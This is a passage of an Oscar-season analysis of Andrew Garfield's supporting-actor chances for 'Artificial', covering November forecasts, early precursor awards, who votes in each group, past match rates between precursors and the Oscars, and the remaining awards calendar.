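However, some recipients of the Spotlight Award were not nominated for an Oscar. Chalamet had also received the award eight years ago for "Beautiful Boy", and Jamie Foxx received it the following year for "Just Mercy". Both were running for Best Supporting Actor, as Garfield is now, and neither was nominated. The festival tends to choose people whom forecasters already expect to do well, so its choice of Garfield confirms that he was a serious contender by mid-November but adds little beyond that.

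### The forecasts in November

Forecasters soon disagreed about who Garfield's rivals were. On 5 November, Katey Rich (2026) argued in *Robert Pattinson Is My Oscar Frontrunner*, published in the Hollywood newsletter The Ankler, that Pattinson would win for Christopher Nolan's "The Odyssey". Only 21% of the pundits The Ankler surveys expected him to be nominated.

By 25 November Garfield had moved to the top of Variety's forecast. Lainey, who reported this, thought he was a serious rival to Giamatti and Rockwell. She also noted that "Artificial" had risen into the top ten for Best Picture on the prediction lists, but warned that such rankings change during the season.

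There are better reasons to be cautious about the projection. Clayton Davis, who writes Variety's Oscar predictions, had praised Garfield on the night of the premiere, so his projection partly reflects the same admiration. Forecasters also read one another, so several of them moving Garfield up at once may reflect only one or two original opinions. And a "projected winner" in an open race is just the most likely of several people. With a 30% chance against five rivals at 14% each, Garfield would be the projected winner but would probably lose.

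Variety also made this projection before any of the season's main groups had voted.

### The first votes

Precursor awards are prizes and nominations before the Oscars that people read as signs of how the Oscars may go. Four of them came between 30 November and 4 December.

| Date | Group | Supporting actor | "Artificial" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November | Gotham Awards | Tom Courtenay, "Queen at Sea", tied with Penélope Cruz, "The Invite" | No awards |
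| 1 December | New York Film Critics Circle | Antonio Banderas, "Tony" | No awards |
| 2 December | National Board of Review | Steve Buscemi, "Wild Horse Nine" | No awards; not among its top films |
| 4 December | Critics Choice Awards (nominations) | Garfield is one of six nominees | Not nominated for Best Picture |

The Gothams matter least to the Oscar race. Men and women compete together for their acting awards, and "Artificial" won nothing, according to the full list of winners in Cinemagia's *Gotham Awards 2026/2027* (2026). Coyle (2026), in *'The Invite' and John Malkovich win at Gotham Awards*, calls the Gothams "far from an Oscar harbinger" and explains that they favour independent and international films and come too early for many late releases to be eligible. "The Odyssey" was also absent, because Universal chose not to submit it.

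The New York critics' vote was a real chance for Garfield, since the film had premiered in their city and several of them had praised him, but they chose Banderas. "Artificial" won none of the group's awards (Coley, 2026, *You Can See Everything and Possible Love Win Big*). The critics gave their top prize to "You Can See Everything", a documentary about another technology founder, Elizabeth Holmes, who went to prison for defrauding investors in her blood-testing company. It is the first documentary to win that prize in the group's 91-year history.

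The National Board of Review's result was worse for the film. The Board named ten top films this year, including its best film. *'Project Hail Mary,' John Malkovich, Sandra Hüller Win National Board of Review* (Ramsay, 2026) gives the complete list, which doesn't include "Artificial". The film isn't among the ten independent films the Board honoured either.

### The Critics Choice nominations

Two days later, Garfield had his first success in a competitive vote, a Critics Choice nomination. The A.V. Club's *The Critics Choice Awards defy the gods and nominate The Odyssey* lists his five fellow nominees as Giamatti, Rockwell, Pattinson, Pattinson's "Odyssey" castmate John Leguizamo, and Guitarricadelafuente, the Spanish singer in "La Bola Negra". So the two early favourites are still in the race, and Katey Rich's unpopular choice has joined them.

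Garfield is the film's only nominee in the main picture, directing and acting categories. "Artificial" is not among the ten Best Picture nominees, and Guadagnino was not nominated for Best Director. Barbaro is not among the six supporting actress nominees, although Neon is campaigning for her as well. Borisov was not nominated for Best Actor, where the nominees are Matt Damon, Ryan Gosling, Anthony Ippolito, John Malkovich, Andrew Scott and John Turturro.

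Borisov's absence is the most interesting of these, because Cheshire predicted in October that he would get the most praise of anyone in the film. Borisov was up against different actors from Garfield, including Malkovich, who had just won at both the Gothams and the National Board of Review, so the result doesn't show that voters preferred Garfield's performance. It does suggest that Neon was sensible to keep Garfield out of Borisov's category.

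Amazon MGM Studios, which dropped "Artificial" in June, has two of the ten Best Picture nominees, "Project Hail Mary" and "I Play Rocky". "Project Hail Mary" also won the National Board of Review's award for best film.

The film's weakness matters for Garfield too. Four of his five rivals, all but Giamatti, are in films that Critics Choice voters also nominated for Best Picture. Voters who love a film talk about it more and tend to vote for it in several categories. Nine of the last ten supporting actor Oscar winners were in films that the Academy nominated for Best Picture.

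The tenth was Culkin, who won in 2025 for "A Real Pain", which neither the Academy nor the Critics Choice voters nominated for Best Picture. Daniel Kaluuya's film, "Judas and the Black Messiah", also missed the Critics Choice list in 2021, but the Academy nominated it and he won. Missing a Critics Choice Best Picture nomination on 4 December is therefore a handicap, but actors have overcome it, usually because the Academy liked the film better than the critics had.

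### Who votes, and how many of them vote for the Oscars

Hardly any of the people who decided these four results can vote for the Oscars, because the Academy's members make films and it does not admit people for reviewing them.

In *Awards Season Has Officially Begun*, Lawson (2026), a member of the New York Film Critics Circle, describes how awards are decided. Small committees of filmmakers and journalists choose the Gotham nominees, and other small committees choose the winners. Some of those filmmakers may be Academy members, but such small groups are a poor guide to how an electorate of thousands will vote. The Circle consists of critics from newspapers, magazines and general-interest websites, who this year argued and voted for about five hours. Lawson doesn't expect their choices to affect the Oscars much, and he was pleased that they had honoured people lower down the rankings.

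He calls the National Board of Review "a shadowy cabal" of filmmakers, critics and other people he can't quite identify, but he considers it arguably more influential than the Circle and a good early guide to which films will stay in contention all season. Its omission of "Artificial" is therefore harder to dismiss than the New York critics' choice of Banderas.

The Critics Choice Association has several hundred members, most of whom review or report on film and television. Many cover the awards race as part of their job, so they know who the favourites are when they vote. The Golden Globes have a similar electorate of several hundred journalists from around the world.

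The American actors' union and BAFTA, the British film academy, share more voters with the Academy than any other awards groups, but neither has announced its choices yet. The union's members choose the Actor Awards (called the Screen Actors Guild Awards until 2026). Most American members of the Academy's Actors Branch belong to the union, but they are a tiny fraction of its membership, which is well over 100,000.

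### How often the precursors have matched

The record for supporting actors over the last ten Oscar ceremonies, from 2017 to 2026, varies a good deal from one group to another:

| Precursor award | Its winner also won the Oscar | Its winner at least received an Oscar nomination |
|---|---|---|
| National Board of Review | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| New York Film Critics Circle | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Golden Globes | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
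| Critics Choice Awards | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Actor Awards | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Actors can lose both the New York and National Board prizes and still win the Oscar, as Robert Downey Jr. did for "Oppenheimer" and Troy Kotsur did for "CODA". Only Culkin won all three.

But both groups' winners usually go on to Oscar nominations, which is less favorable for Garfield. Every National Board winner in this period was nominated, which is encouraging for Buscemi, as were eight of the ten New York winners, which is fairly encouraging for Banderas. The Critics Choice voters nominated Garfield and five other men, but neither Buscemi nor Banderas. If both receive Oscar nominations, only three places will remain for those six.

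The Critics Choice record favours Garfield. Over the last five years the association nominated 30 supporting actors, six each year, and 22 of them went on to Oscar nominations, close to the maximum of 25 set by the Academy's five places a year. Only Jesse Plemons, Jeremy Strong and Delroy Lindo received Oscar nominations in those years without a Critics Choice nomination. On this record, Banderas and Buscemi probably won't both be nominated, and an actor in Garfield's position gets an Oscar nomination about three times in four.

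This is a rough guide, because ten ceremonies is a small sample. Some of the 22 were also overwhelming favourites who would have got in whatever the critics did, so their success is weak evidence about anyone in a closer race. Even a reliable pattern can break quickly. The Critics Choice winner had gone on to win the Oscar nine times running before last season, when Jacob Elordi won the Critics Choice award for "Frankenstein", Stellan Skarsgård won the Golden Globe for "Sentimental Value" and Sean Penn won the Oscar for "One Battle After Another".

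Critics Choice voters are not in the Academy, but their awards have matched the Oscars much more often than the New York critics' have. One reason is that they pick their winners in January, when the field has narrowed. The other is probably that the New York critics meet in a room and enjoy surprising people, whereas a large group of awards reporters voting separately will usually choose the favourite. A Critics Choice win for Garfield would be a good sign, but partly because it would show that people already expected him to win.

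### The dates that remain

The Golden Globes will announce their nominations on Monday 7 December, the same day that the Academy opens its preliminary voting, according to bobwp (2026), in *Diverse Awards News in Movie News*. Preliminary voting produces shortlists for categories such as documentary and international feature, but not for acting, so it does not affect Garfield. It does cover music, so the film's first news from the Academy could be whether Damon Albarn's score is shortlisted.

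The Globes have separate lead acting categories for dramas and comedies, but only one supporting actor category, with six nominees. Garfield will therefore compete against the same actors there as at other awards, however the Globes classify the film.

The main dates after that are:

- **15 December:** the Academy publishes its shortlists.
- **25 December:** "Artificial" opens in selected American cinemas.
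- **3 January:** the Critics Choice Awards take place in Santa Monica, California.
- **7 January:** Garfield receives his Palm Springs award.
- **8 January:** the film opens across the United States.
- **10 January:** the Golden Globes ceremony.
- **11 to 15 January:** Academy members vote on the Oscar nominations.
- **21 January:** the Academy announces the nominations.
- **25 February to 4 March:** members vote on the winners.
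- **14 March:** the Oscars ceremony.

Neon has packed a lot into the eight days before Oscar nominations voting opens. Garfield could win at the Critics Choice Awards on a Sunday, give a speech in Palm Springs on the Thursday, see the film open nationwide on the Friday and win a Golden Globe on the Sunday, the day before voting opens. If audiences ignore the film on 8 January, voters will read about that too, with only five days for the impression to fade.
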